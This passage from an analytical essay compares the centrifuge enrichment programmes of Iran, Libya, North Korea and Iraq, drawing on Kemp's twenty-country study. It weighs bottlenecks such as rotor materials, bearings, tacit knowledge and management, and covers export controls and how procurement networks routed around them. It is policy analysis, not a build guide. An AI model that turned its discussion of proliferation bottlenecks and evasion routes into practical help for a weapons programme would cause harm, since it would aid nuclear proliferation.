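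The most convincing explanation is that Iran had been trying to make centrifuges, while Libya had been trying to buy them. Iran's researchers worked on domestic production from the beginning. They did badly for about a decade, but by the end of it Iran had engineers who knew why rotors failed and workshops that could make the parts. When foreign suppliers cancelled an order for magnets in 2002 or 2003, Iran lost part of its P-2 effort but continued with the P-1. When Libya's suppliers failed to deliver rotors, no one in Libya could make them. In 2004 the IAEA found that Libya had got nearly all its nuclear equipment from abroad.

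Iran also needed foreign designs, steel, aluminium and conversion technology, and it may have needed the parts that Libya had first ordered. Its advantage over Libya was that it could make better use of what it imported.

Scientific staff probably mattered too, but the number of people assigned to the project is a poor guide, since Iran says it had only three researchers until 1993. Both governments gave much the same reason for waiting. Libya said in 1984 that it lacked the people to build centrifuges, and Iran said that until 2002 it lacked the ability to make P-2s. Iran used the wait to work on an easier machine and bring in a university, while Libya got assembled machines from the network and then ordered harder ones. Libya might not have been able to do what Iran did, since it had fewer trained engineers and much less industry.

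A lack of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas that centrifuges enrich, would have stopped Libya even if its centrifuges had worked. Iran had a conversion plant that made hundreds of tonnes of UF6, based on Chinese technology unrelated to Khan. The two countries therefore shared a supplier only for their centrifuges. Comparing them would be a fair test of what the network could do for a customer only if Libya had also had its own conversion plant.

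The embargo also delayed Libya by several years, roughly from 1992 until it renewed the deal. But the embargo does not explain why Libya's cascades were still unfinished in 2002, five years after machines and parts had arrived. Iran also faced restrictions, and for longer.

### What two cases cannot settle

Iran had more engineers, more workshops, a better source of UF6, more time and a more persistent government than Libya. Two countries are too few to show how much each advantage helped, or whether one alone would have been enough. Scholars have also argued that authoritarian governments differ in how well they manage their scientists. The two cases are consistent with that idea but are not enough to test it.

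The two programmes were also connected. Libya had originally ordered most of the equipment that reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. The embargo that slowed Libya may therefore have helped Iran, which would exaggerate the contrast between them. It is hard to know by how much, because the parts were poor and Iran took several more years to get a machine working.

The testimony also has biases. Iran had good reason to present its early research as small, civilian and unsuccessful. If it was hiding a larger effort, the centrifuge was harder to master than Iran's account implies. Libya was giving up its programme in exchange for better relations with the West, and may have wanted to appear frank and harmless. If its engineers knew more than they admitted, Libya was closer to success than it seemed. However, the IAEA examined Libya's equipment and workshops, and its findings make a large deception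 there unlikely.

The biggest problem with comparing Iran and Libya is that Libya's programme had less time. Libya stopped about six and a half years after its first assembled centrifuges arrived. Iran had three researchers and no reliable machine six and a half years after it received its first drawings, and it still had no full cascade enriching uranium six and a half years after the last of its main deliveries. If Iran had given up at either point, it would also be recorded as a failure. Libya's prospects in 2003 were worse than Iran's had been, because it had no rotors for its new machines and no way to make UF6, but its government ended the programme too early to show whether another five or ten years would have been enough.

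## What visits, satellite images and photographs show about North Korea

North Korea expelled international inspectors in April 2009, while it was still denying that it had any centrifuges. Outsiders therefore know far less about its programme than about Iran's or Libya's. Their evidence consists of statements by people with reasons to mislead, one visit of a few hours, satellite images, and photographs that the government chose to publish. This evidence establishes that North Korea runs a large enrichment industry using a Pakistani type of centrifuge, but not when it began or who made the parts.

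### Centrifuges for missiles

Pakistan and North Korea had traded conventional arms for decades before they traded nuclear technology. In the early 1990s Pakistan wanted North Korea's medium-range No Dong missile, which Khan's laboratory used as the basis for Pakistan's Ghauri. By the middle of the decade Pakistan was short of cash, but it had nuclear technology to offer. North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium production under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, and Pakistan could give it another way to make bomb material. Squassoni (2006), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report for the US Congress, describes this motive for a swap but finds it hard to date the start of the nuclear trade.

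The main document behind the claim of a swap is a letter dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, who managed North Korea's missile and nuclear trade. It contains a request for Khan to hand over "the agreed documents, components, etc." to be flown back to North Korea on the plane that has delivered missile parts. According to The Hindu, Pakistani officials called the letter a fake, and the Washington Post, which published it, could not verify the details. An unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thought it genuine because it shows Khan personally running the shipments, which he was by then denying. That argument is reasonable, but the letter reached the press only through Khan.

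The letter also says that a Pakistani military official received $3 million. In a 2003 letter to his wife, quoted by NDTV, Khan wrote that a general had taken the same amount from the North Koreans and asked him to supply drawings and machines. Both letters came from Khan, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

Khan reportedly admitted sending North Korea centrifuge designs, a few assembled machines, some depleted UF6 and a "shopping list" of equipment for making thousands more, according to Nuclear Engineering International. President Musharraf said in February 2004 that Pakistan's investigation had found no transfers to North Korea. In 2005 he said that Khan had exported "probably a dozen" centrifuges there (AFP, 2005), and a year later he put the number at 12 to 20. Musharraf gave these figures after two years of questioning Khan, so they may be Khan's own.

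In July 2008 Khan told the Associated Press that Pakistan's army had supervised the loading of used P-1 centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000. CBS News' *Khan* carried the interview, along with a denial from Musharraf's spokesman. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the agency in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, accepted that a transfer had taken place under Musharraf but said the army had not known (AFP). Khan then said the news agency had misinterpreted him, according to VOA. ISIS's *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* notes that he also called a newspaper report a "pack of lies" although it drew on a statement he had written himself.

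Two of Khan's more dramatic claims have no other source. He said that North Korean officials showed him three dismantled nuclear weapons in 1999, and that the country might have had 3,000 or more centrifuges by 2002. The analyst Jeffrey Lewis rejects the weapons claim in 38 North's *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America’s DPRK Policy* (2010), because three bombs would have needed far more plutonium than American intelligence thought North Korea could have made. The story also made Khan's own help look harmless. Lewis thinks Khan was extrapolating when he gave the centrifuge figure, because Pakistan had removed him from his laboratory in 2001. Lewis also doubts the 13 trips to North Korea that Squassoni and others report, and accepts only two, in 1994 and 1999.

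The claim that complete centrifuges went to North Korea is fairly well supported, because Khan and the Pakistani government both made it, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. The claim that the army took part rests on Khan's word. North Korea denied all of it. In January 2004 its vice foreign minister, Kim Gye-gwan, told American visitors that it had no enrichment programme, no facilities and no scientists trained for it (Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2004*).

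### The accusation of 2002

In June 2002 American intelligence agencies thought North Korea was mainly doing enrichment research. In July they learned that it had recently bought 150 tons of aluminium tubes from Russia, and by September they had concluded that it was preparing for production. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang that October. The Americans said the officials had admitted to the programme. North Korea later blamed a translation error, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

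In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The United States halted the fuel oil deliveries promised under the Agreed Framework. North Korea then expelled the inspectors who were monitoring the plutonium freeze, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor.

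Other governments wanted to know where the plant was, but the CIA could not tell them. A Chinese deputy foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, said in June 2004 that Washington had presented no convincing evidence and that China did not know whether the programme existed (Dawn). China was hosting the talks on the crisis and had an interest in calming it, but South Korea, an American ally, privately had similar doubts, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 02 February, 2004* (2004).

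The tubes were ambiguous evidence because they also had ordinary uses, as LaMontagne (2004) pointed out in *Déjà-Vu All Over Again*. American credibility was also low, since the weapons Washington had said were in Iraq had not turned up. Harrison (2005) accused the Bush administration in *Did North Korea Cheat?* of presenting a worst case as fact.

American officials became less sure that North Korea had an enrichment programme. In 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior intelligence officer for North Korea, told senators that he had "high confidence" that the country had acquired enrichment materials but only "mid-confidence" that a programme existed. According to the Irish Times' *US officials uncertain about N Korea's nuclear capability*, "mid-confidence" means that the information is uncorroborated or open to several readings. North Korea gave the Americans limited access to show that it had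 used the tubes in two conventional weapons. One sample it provided carried traces of enriched uranium, and nobody has established where they came from.

The accusation that North Korea was building an enrichment plant in 2002 looks more plausible now than it did in 2007. Lewis wrote in 2010 that a large plant under construction in 2002 was not very plausible, but by 2025 he had evidence of one. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, by Lewis and Lair, reproduces a 2002 satellite image of a building under construction at Kangson, near Pyongyang. It identifies the building as an enrichment plant and lists it as complete in 2003. If this is right, the CIA was correct that North Korea was building a plant, even though the tubes were weak evidence for it. The image cannot show when North Korea installed centrifuges inside.

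### Yongbyon, 12 November 2010

North Korea ended the argument over whether it had centrifuges by showing them to three visitors from Stanford University: Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that Hecker had expected to see a couple of dozen machines. From an observation deck at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, he saw more than a thousand in two long halls. *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a clean, modern plant whose control room would not have looked out of place in the United States.

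Hecker's hosts hurried his group along, and the chief process engineer answered questions only when pressed. The engineer said that there were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and that they were making 3.5% enriched uranium for a small power reactor under construction nearby. He denied that the machines were P-1s and said the rotors contained iron, so Hecker inferred that they were probably P-2s with steel rotors. The stated capacity supports this inference, because it works out to 4 SWU a year per machine, too much for a P-1.

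The visitors could not check whether the plant was running. The engineer insisted that it was, and Hecker saw nothing to contradict him, but Hecker noted that cascades of this size usually take much longer to bring into full operation. The engineer also said that North Korea had made every component itself. Hecker got no concrete answers when he asked about bearings and the machines used to form rotors.

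Hecker also could not rule out a second plant. He had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it still contained equipment for making reactor fuel, and his hosts said they had begun converting it in April 2009. Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls it plausible that North Korea filled the halls at about one cascade a month. But workers who could install 2,000 centrifuges that quickly had almost certainly practised somewhere else first.

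### What the photographs added

Outsiders saw no more of the centrifuges until state media published pictures of the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, walking through an enrichment hall in September 2024, and more pictures in January 2025. Analysts matched the two sets to Kangson and Yongbyon. *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, from VERTIC, a London group that studies how to verify arms agreements, finds that the machines look like the German G-2, from which the P-2 derives, and fit Hecker's description. The casings could hide internal improvements.

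Lewis and Lair used the photographs to count machines in each hall. The running total in the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Hall | Completed | Centrifuges | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 | 3,936 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 | 5,904 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 8,528 |
| Yongbyon, third hall | 2022 | 1,968 | 10,496 |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 12,464 |

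They put the combined output at about 50,000 SWU a year, enough for 232 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. VERTIC's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 centrifuges is similar. VERTIC calculates that North Korea could have produced up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes of HEU by the end of 2025. Its previous estimate, for the end of 2023, ranged from 280 kilograms to 2.1 tonnes, which shows how uncertain such estimates were before the photographs appeared. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister gave a figure of up to two tonnes (Arab News' *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium*).

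By then North Korea was building another hall at Yongbyon. Satellite images show that work began in mid-December 2024, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) found that the building had almost the same floor area as Kangson, with pillars that probably carry a vibration-free floor. In June 2025 the IAEA's Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that the building resembled Kangson. In April 2026 he said he expected a significant increase in capacity, but that it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews (2026)).

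Kim toured the finished hall on 3 June 2026, and state media again published photographs. On 28 August the IAEA reported that the building could hold up to 28 cascades on two floors (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). The agency could not confirm how many centrifuges there were, how well they performed or how much they ran (Financial News, 2026).

Independent estimates of the number of centrifuges in the new hall differ by a factor of two. One expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) counts about 4,600, while VERTIC counts about 9,184 (Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*). Both find 28 cascades, but they disagree about whether each contains about 164 centrifuges or about 328. Cascade size is also uncertain at the first Yongbyon hall, where Hecker's guide spoke of six cascades and Lewis and Lair count twelve half the size,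 but there both descriptions give the same total.

VERTIC's count would bring North Korea's capacity to 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Adding the lower count to Lewis and Lair's total, at 4 SWU per machine, gives a capacity of about 68,000 SWU a year. Actual production depends on how steadily the halls run and whether some of them make reactor fuel.

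### Where the machines came from

North Korea could have filled its centrifuge halls with imported parts, made the parts itself from foreign materials, or made nearly everything at home, as it says it did.

There is good evidence that North Korea imported many centrifuge parts in the early years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*, a former State Department official said that North Korea had probably imported enough components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, and perhaps for as many as 7,000. North Korea may still have lacked some essential parts. Squassoni cites a Japanese report that Pakistan sent 2,000 to 3,000 rotors. Lewis and Lair say that customs data on parts imported in the early 2000s fit the P-2 centrifuge.

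The highest of these estimates is just enough for the roughly 5,900 machines at Kangson and in the first Yongbyon hall. It falls about 1,500 machines short by 2013 and nearly 5,500 short by 2024, even without counting the newest hall. North Korea must therefore have made thousands of centrifuges itself or, much less likely, kept importing parts on a large scale under heavy sanctions without anyone documenting it.

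But North Korea could make the machines at home and still rely on foreign help. Hecker listed items that could limit production, including maraging steel, special bearings, magnets and vacuum equipment, and said outsiders knew little about which of these North Korea could make. He also cited earlier work by Albright and Brannan showing that North Koreans had trained at Khan's laboratory and that the country bought through Chinese companies. The training would have helped with skills that drawings don't convey. Musharraf wrote that in 1999 he asked Khan about reports that North Korean experts had come for secret briefings on centrifuges, and that Khan denied the reports.

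Pakistan may also have supplied the building's plan. Lewis and Lair found that the first two halls at Yongbyon are the same length inside as the original halls at Kahuta, and Kangson has a similar layout. As for more recent help, Grossi said in April 2026 that the IAEA had seen no evidence of Russian technology in the weapons programme (BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026)).

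Most likely, Pakistan provided sample machines, drawings and training, traders supplied many of the early parts, and North Korean workshops gradually took over making them, probably still using some foreign materials. Kelly's claim that North Korea had well over a thousand centrifuges from about 1998 would mean it bought its first plant nearly complete. No published evidence supports this, and the CIA dated the start of the programme to 2000.

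Unlike Libya, North Korea already made uranium tetrafluoride, the compound from which plants make UF6, for its plutonium programme. Gary Samore, a former White House official, thought that converting it to UF6 was relatively easy. Hecker's hosts told him that they had done so.

### How long it took

Any estimate of the time North Korea needed depends on two uncertain dates. The table gives the time from each of four possible starting points to the completion of Kangson and to Hecker's visit.

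| Starting point | Years to Kangson (2003) | Years to Hecker's visit (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987: reported purchase of a German furnace suitable for rotor production | 16 | 23 |
| 1994: Khan's first visit, by Lewis's account | 9 | 16 |
| 1997: first reported orders for P-1 components | 6 | 13 |
| 2000: the CIA's date for the start of the programme | 3 | 10 |

The shortest and longest figures differ by 20 years. Hecker believes North Korea began in the 1970s or 1980s but did not push hard until it dealt with Khan in the 1990s. The furnace is a poor starting point because it had many other uses. The CIA's date is probably too late, given the reported orders from 1997 and the letter of 1998. The orders are the best available marker for the start of serious work, although the only source for them is one unnamed Pakistani official.

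North Korea probably began enriching uranium after 2003, because a plant takes time to start working once its building is finished. It built the Kangson annex in 2024, and the IAEA saw signs of operation there only in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. Enrichment probably began before 2010, since the engineers at Yongbyon must have learned their trade on earlier machines. Counting from 1997, North Korea therefore most likely took between 6 and 13 years to get a large cascade working. Only its own records, or inspectors inside Kangson, could narrow that range much.

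## What comparisons across countries show about the bottlenecks

Iran took about 19 years to go from its first centrifuge drawings to its first full cascade, and North Korea probably took 6 to 13 years from its first orders for parts. Australia started a programme in 1965 with three people, never employed more than six, and had a working cascade in just under six years.

Iran, Libya and North Korea were each short of several things, so their records cannot show which shortage mattered most. Comparing more countries makes it easier to weigh each possible bottleneck separately: rotor materials, precision machining, bearings and other bought parts, tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down), cascade operation, and management.

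### Materials, machining and bought parts

Export controls mostly cover goods, and rotor materials are among the most important goods on the lists. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all looked abroad for theirs, and even the Dutch had to go to Switzerland for their strongest aluminium. But a country that uses a weaker material, and so has slower rotors, can make up for it with more machines. The Soviet Union made weapons material with large numbers of small, simple centrifuges.

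Machining looks like less of an obstacle, at least for simple machines. The American and British engineers who began in 1960 had only basic metalworking equipment, while Libya received a precision workshop in 2001 and made no centrifuges with it. Jointed rotors need bellows, which are much harder to make, so a country that starts with them takes on a machining problem it could have postponed.

Wood and colleagues blame bearings for the wartime American failure, but that problem was solved by the mid-1950s. Buying parts could still be difficult much later, as when foreign suppliers cancelled Iran's order for P-2 magnets. In most of these cases, a shortage of goods affected which centrifuge a country built and how soon. Only Libya, which made almost nothing itself, could not work around the shortage.

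### Kemp's comparison of twenty countries

Kemp (2014) made the broadest comparison in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, tracing centrifuge development in twenty countries and drawing partly on formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had advised the State Department on non-proliferation. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also referred there to 21 programmes, so he may have counted two for one country.

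Kemp gave more of his figures the same year in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a collection on nuclear power and proliferation. Seventeen of the twenty countries started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover. Fourteen developed them far enough for weapons without foreign assistance. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) also reports fourteen, while Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives thirteen in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. A single borderline case would explain the difference, which does not affect the argument.

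Unaided programmes with known dates took 25 months on average, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge that was ready for mass production. Kemp gives staff numbers for three of the programmes he describes. The last column of the table shows the largest staff multiplied by the time taken.

| Programme | Technical staff | Time | Most labour it could have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1960 | Up to 15 | About 15 months | 19 person-years |
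| Britain, from 1960 | Up to 15 | About 15 months | 19 person-years |
| Australia, from 1965 | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years, to a working cascade | 36 person-years |

Australia's was the slowest of the unaided programmes, largely because its staff was tiny. None of its engineers had worked on enrichment or fast-spinning machinery before. In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2025, Kemp compared designing a centrifuge to completing three or four doctoral dissertations. Iran's three researchers had no reliable machine after six years, but they were trying to copy a much harder design.

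Kemp considers making centrifuges in quantity a larger job than designing one, but an easier one. He estimates in the chapter that 5,000 basic machines could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, and that 15 to 30 workers could build them in a year. In 1959 the German firm DEGUSSA offered a centrifuge of this kind for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money. At that price, 5,000 would cost about $9 million, and the buildings, pipework and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges.

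These figures assume a fairly good centrifuge. Producing 25 kilograms takes about 4,800 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, so each machine has to deliver nearly 1 SWU a year. The centrifuge Zippe built in Virginia delivered less than half of that, so a country whose machines only matched it would need more than twice as many.

Kemp told MIT News that technology was once a barrier but that the barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". The tools needed to make a centrifuge were advanced in the 1950s, but ordinary industry had since surpassed them. His chapter gives a later date, the end of the 1990s, for when nearly any country could get the technology and information. His averages suggest that the barrier was already low for some countries in the 1960s, when many of the programmes began. The countries that gained access later must have been less industrial ones, and fewer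 of those have tried.

### How far the twenty cases go

Kemp uses the phrase "without foreign assistance" loosely, since the chapter mentions some outside contribution to most of the twenty programmes. The United States hired Zippe, and in 1960 it passed the technology to Britain. West Germany hired two former prisoners from the Soviet project, and Dutch designers learned the basic ideas from one of them at a conference. Israeli students studied centrifuge physics with American experts. Most countries that started after 1960 worked from Zippe's published reports.

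Kemp could fairly reply that countries that relied on a published report show how little secrecy achieves, because a government cannot take the report back. But the two programmes that took 15 months had more than a report to work from, so Australia is probably a better guide to what a small team can do with public information.

His sample also consists of countries that acquired centrifuges, although it includes Libya, whose programme he says never succeeded. States that tried briefly and gave up are hard to find, and leaving them out makes the task look easier. Former technical directors may also understate how much foreign help they had.

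*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the countries that caused most concern, takes nearly the opposite view. It says Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and turned to illicit or questionable foreign procurement. Kemp points out that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran all had centrifuge programmes before they received outside help, and he thinks Pakistan's and Iran's would almost certainly have succeeded alone. Having a programme does not prove that a state could build a working centrifuge, but a state that could build one may still buy abroad because it expects that to be quicker.

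Kemp's study is strong evidence that a small, competent team in a country with ordinary industry can build a basic centrifuge within a few years. His claim that nearly every state could do it is a prediction, because most of the countries in his averages were already industrialised, and poorer ones such as China and India had large nuclear establishments to draw on.

### Keeping the machines running

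A design that is ready for mass production still has to survive years of use. In his 2025 lecture, Kemp said that Japan built a large enrichment capacity but almost all of it eventually broke because Japanese engineers kept repeating a mistake. He grouped Brazil with Japan. Japan had ample materials, machine tools and trained people, so keeping centrifuges running reliably for years seems to be a separate skill from building them.

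Breakdowns may matter less to a weapons program than to a commercial one. Kemp counts a plant as a success if it is good enough to make a weapon, even if it could not sell reactor fuel at a profit. A government that wants a few dozen kilograms of HEU can tolerate breakdowns as long as it can keep making replacements. Iran could make them in 2007, but Libya could not make its own rotors and would have had to stop.

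### Knowledge that drawings leave out

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge holds back nuclear programmes is in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that much of the work depended on judgement that younger designers learned from older ones. If a whole generation retired without successors, some of the ability to make nuclear weapons could disappear.

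MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at the countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American bomb, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed it. The Soviet Union and Britain still needed years of their own work to build a bomb.

Their evidence concerns bombs, and the record for centrifuges is more mixed. Governments clearly valued experienced people. The United States and West Germany hired veterans of the Soviet project, and North Koreans reportedly trained at Khan's laboratory. But the Australians built a working centrifuge without any such veteran. A team working on a simple centrifuge seems able to acquire the tacit knowledge it needs by trial and error, in about two years with a dozen people or perhaps six years with a handful.

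A harder design requires more knowledge of this kind. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's stolen plans did not explain why Urenco's designers had chosen certain materials or dimensions. An engineer who does not know the reason for a specification cannot tell whether changing it is safe. Pakistan had to change many specifications because its drawings were incomplete.

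### When foreign help slows a programme

Montgomery uses the Khan network to argue that the spread of a technology can delay the countries that receive it. He divides the process into four stages: the technology reaches new users, they put it into use, they fit it into the rest of their programme, and other governments try to contain the effects. Khan handled the first stage well, but his customers had trouble with the second and third, and his activities eventually alerted the governments responsible for the fourth.

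Pakistan's trouble began when its engineers dropped their plans for a simpler, single-tube centrifuge in favor of a design Khan had brought. That design had a jointed rotor, and Urenco had already abandoned it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simple machines that countries developed themselves. Kemp adds that Pakistan had to make so many compromises that the machine lost its advantage in performance. He puts the actual output of Iran's version at 0.6 to 1.0 SWU a year, about the same as that of the centrifuge DEGUSSA was offering in 1959.

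Comparing six years with two may exaggerate the harm. Pakistan enriched its first uranium less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands, so its prototype worked about as soon as the average home-grown one. Much of the delay probably came afterwards, when Pakistan had to turn the prototype into a machine it could make by the thousand. Khan also brought a list of suppliers and won the prime minister's support, and nobody knows how quickly the simpler project would have moved without either.

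Iran and Libya received the same design. In a remark that Montgomery quotes, Khan admitted that neither country had the industry, the skilled staff or the expertise for it. Montgomery concludes more generally that the states most eager for help are often the least able to use it. This can also distort the statistics, because if weak programmes are the ones that look for help, programmes with help will look slow even when the help was useful.

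Another drawback of foreign help was that Khan's customers all used similar parts, so intelligence agencies that understood one programme knew what to look for in the others. According to Montgomery, this knowledge later helped the people who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with Stuxnet, a computer virus. He calls the overall effect of the spread of centrifuges "a nonproliferation success".

That judgement is too favourable. North Korea chose the better P-2 design and learned to make the parts. Montgomery points out that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring the test forward. But analysts now estimate that North Korea has well over 12,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani type, and Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 2025, most of them derived from Khan's designs. Khan's help may have slowed its recipients at first, but two of them still built large enrichment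 industries.

### Management

Successful nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those that began later took about 17, even though the technology was older by then. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, blames management for the slowdown. He argues that scientists do best when political leaders respect their professional judgement, and that rulers who govern through personal loyalty tend to interfere, demand quick results and punish people who report problems. Iraq is his main example of such interference. China succeeded in the 1960s although it was poor, which he attributes partly to the independence its nuclear scientists managed to keep.

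Hymans and Kemp seem to disagree about whether the bomb has become easier to build, partly because Kemp measures how long it takes to design a single centrifuge, while Hymans measures how long a whole project takes to produce a weapon. The countries trying to build one have also changed. By the 1980s many of the best-organised states had either built nuclear weapons or decided against them, which left a weaker group still trying. The average of 17 years for later projects comes from the few that succeeded.

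Factors other than poor management could also explain the delays. Export controls tightened over the same decades, and states that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to work in secret. Either could have added years. Still, other studies that Montgomery cites give Hymans's explanation some support. They find that highly personal dictatorships, apart from military ones, pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often.

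Kemp accepts part of this argument. He told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. He added that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. If he is right, the same control might only delay a programme like Iran's but stop one like Libya's, which depended on its suppliers for nearly everything. Controls may therefore work best against the programmes that were already least likely to succeed.

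### Iraq, 1987 to 1991

Iraq had money, trained engineers and better foreign help than Khan gave his customers, so it is a useful test of these explanations. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. It began work on centrifuges in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design based on the work of Jesse Beams. Exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that by early 1988 Iraq was having trouble making components and running test machines. The head of the programme, Mahdi Obeidi, later wrote that he had also obtained Zippe's published report, so Iraq had much the same written guidance as Australia.

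Iraq then found help in Germany, where a firm called H+H became one of its most important contacts. The firm's co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, denied an Iraqi's account of a direct request for assistance and said the help had begun piecemeal. Iraq also recruited German engineers who had worked on Urenco centrifuges, and they supplied stolen Urenco designs. According to Kemp, only Iraq and South Africa seem to have received foreign assistance that was sound enough and early enough to speed up their programmes.

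Iraq still did not test a successful centrifuge until 1990, months before the war of January 1991, and the test used a carbon-fibre rotor from Germany. By then Iraq had been working on centrifuges for about three years, about two of them with German help. The average programme in Kemp's study had a centrifuge ready for mass production in that time without such help. Iraq's machine was better than the ones those programmes usually started with, but Iraq could not yet produce it in quantity.

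Iraq had the published report, the stolen designs, money and expert advice, so a lack of these can hardly explain the delay. Its engineers still had to learn to make and assemble the parts, and the Germans could shorten that work but not do all of it. The delay fits Hymans's account of bad management but does not prove it. Three years is near the slow end of Kemp's usual range and well short of Australia's six. The war then ended the programme before it was clear whether Iraq could make centrifuges by the hundred.

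Iraq also weakens the argument that buying abroad exposes a programme. Foreign governments had suspected since the early 1980s that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, and its centrifuge team was dealing with several German suppliers. But outsiders missed the centrifuge programme until Iraq disclosed it during an IAEA inspection after the war.

### Three rounds of export controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in the mid-1970s, is the main body for coordinating controls. Its members are exporting countries that agree on common rules for nuclear sales. Myron Kratzer, a former US official, told Kemp that Brazil's programme was a bigger reason for the group's creation than India's nuclear test of 1974, which many accounts cite. The group's early rules left large gaps, and governments mostly closed them after someone had used them.

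| Prompted by | Main change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's purchases | In 1984 supplier governments listed centrifuge components in detail | Industrial goods that also had nuclear uses |
| Iraq's programme | In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control dual-use goods as well | Trade through countries outside the group |
| The Khan network | In April 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every UN member to control such exports | Weak enforcement, and centrifuges that a country makes for itself |

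Resolution 1540 addressed the gap that had let SCOPE make parts for Libya's centrifuges without breaking Malaysian law. It required every government to have a law covering such work, although a government could still fail to pass or enforce one. In 2003 the United States and its partners had also set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to intercept suspicious cargo.

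Many governments now also have "catch-all" controls, which forbid the sale of any item, listed or not, if there is reason to think it will help a weapons programme. In principle, these could cover even the ordinary goods used to make a simple centrifuge. Kemp points out that they work only if somebody has already detected the programme and most other states agree that its purpose is military. He thinks neither is likely when a country develops its own centrifuge in secret.

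Each round of controls seems to have moved the trade more than reduced it. Iraq made its German purchases after the 1984 list came into use. In the 1990s Khan's network relied on Dubai, and later on Malaysia, both outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Working from there added middlemen, inexperienced workshops and long shipping routes, and some parts for Libya never arrived. The controls therefore probably raised the cost of a centrifuge programme and lowered its quality, even where they did not prevent it.

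They could also push a country from one technology to another. In another chapter of Sokolski's book, Richard Cleary describes American efforts to stop France from selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. France cancelled the sale around the end of May 1978. American intelligence thought the chances of a Pakistani explosives programme had "sharply diminished", but Khan's team had enriched its first uranium about eight weeks before the cancellation.

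### Controls and demand

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not want them enough, so export controls alone do not explain why so few states have them. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with centrifuges stopped at having the option to build weapons. Italy and Sweden both developed the technology and went no further. Montgomery likewise thinks that Japan, Australia and West Germany did not go beyond exploring weapons because they had no clear reason to. Jenkins counts only nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of which gave it up before they had a weapon.

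Governments often tried to reduce both supply and demand. In 1975 the United States wanted South Korea to give up a French reprocessing plant. It put pressure on France and threatened to withdraw the American troops who protected South Korea, which then cancelled the purchase. Cleary thinks the long American relationship with South Korea mattered more than the diplomacy over the plant. He concludes that restrictions on supply can delay a government that is set on making its own fuel, but cannot replace a political settlement with it.

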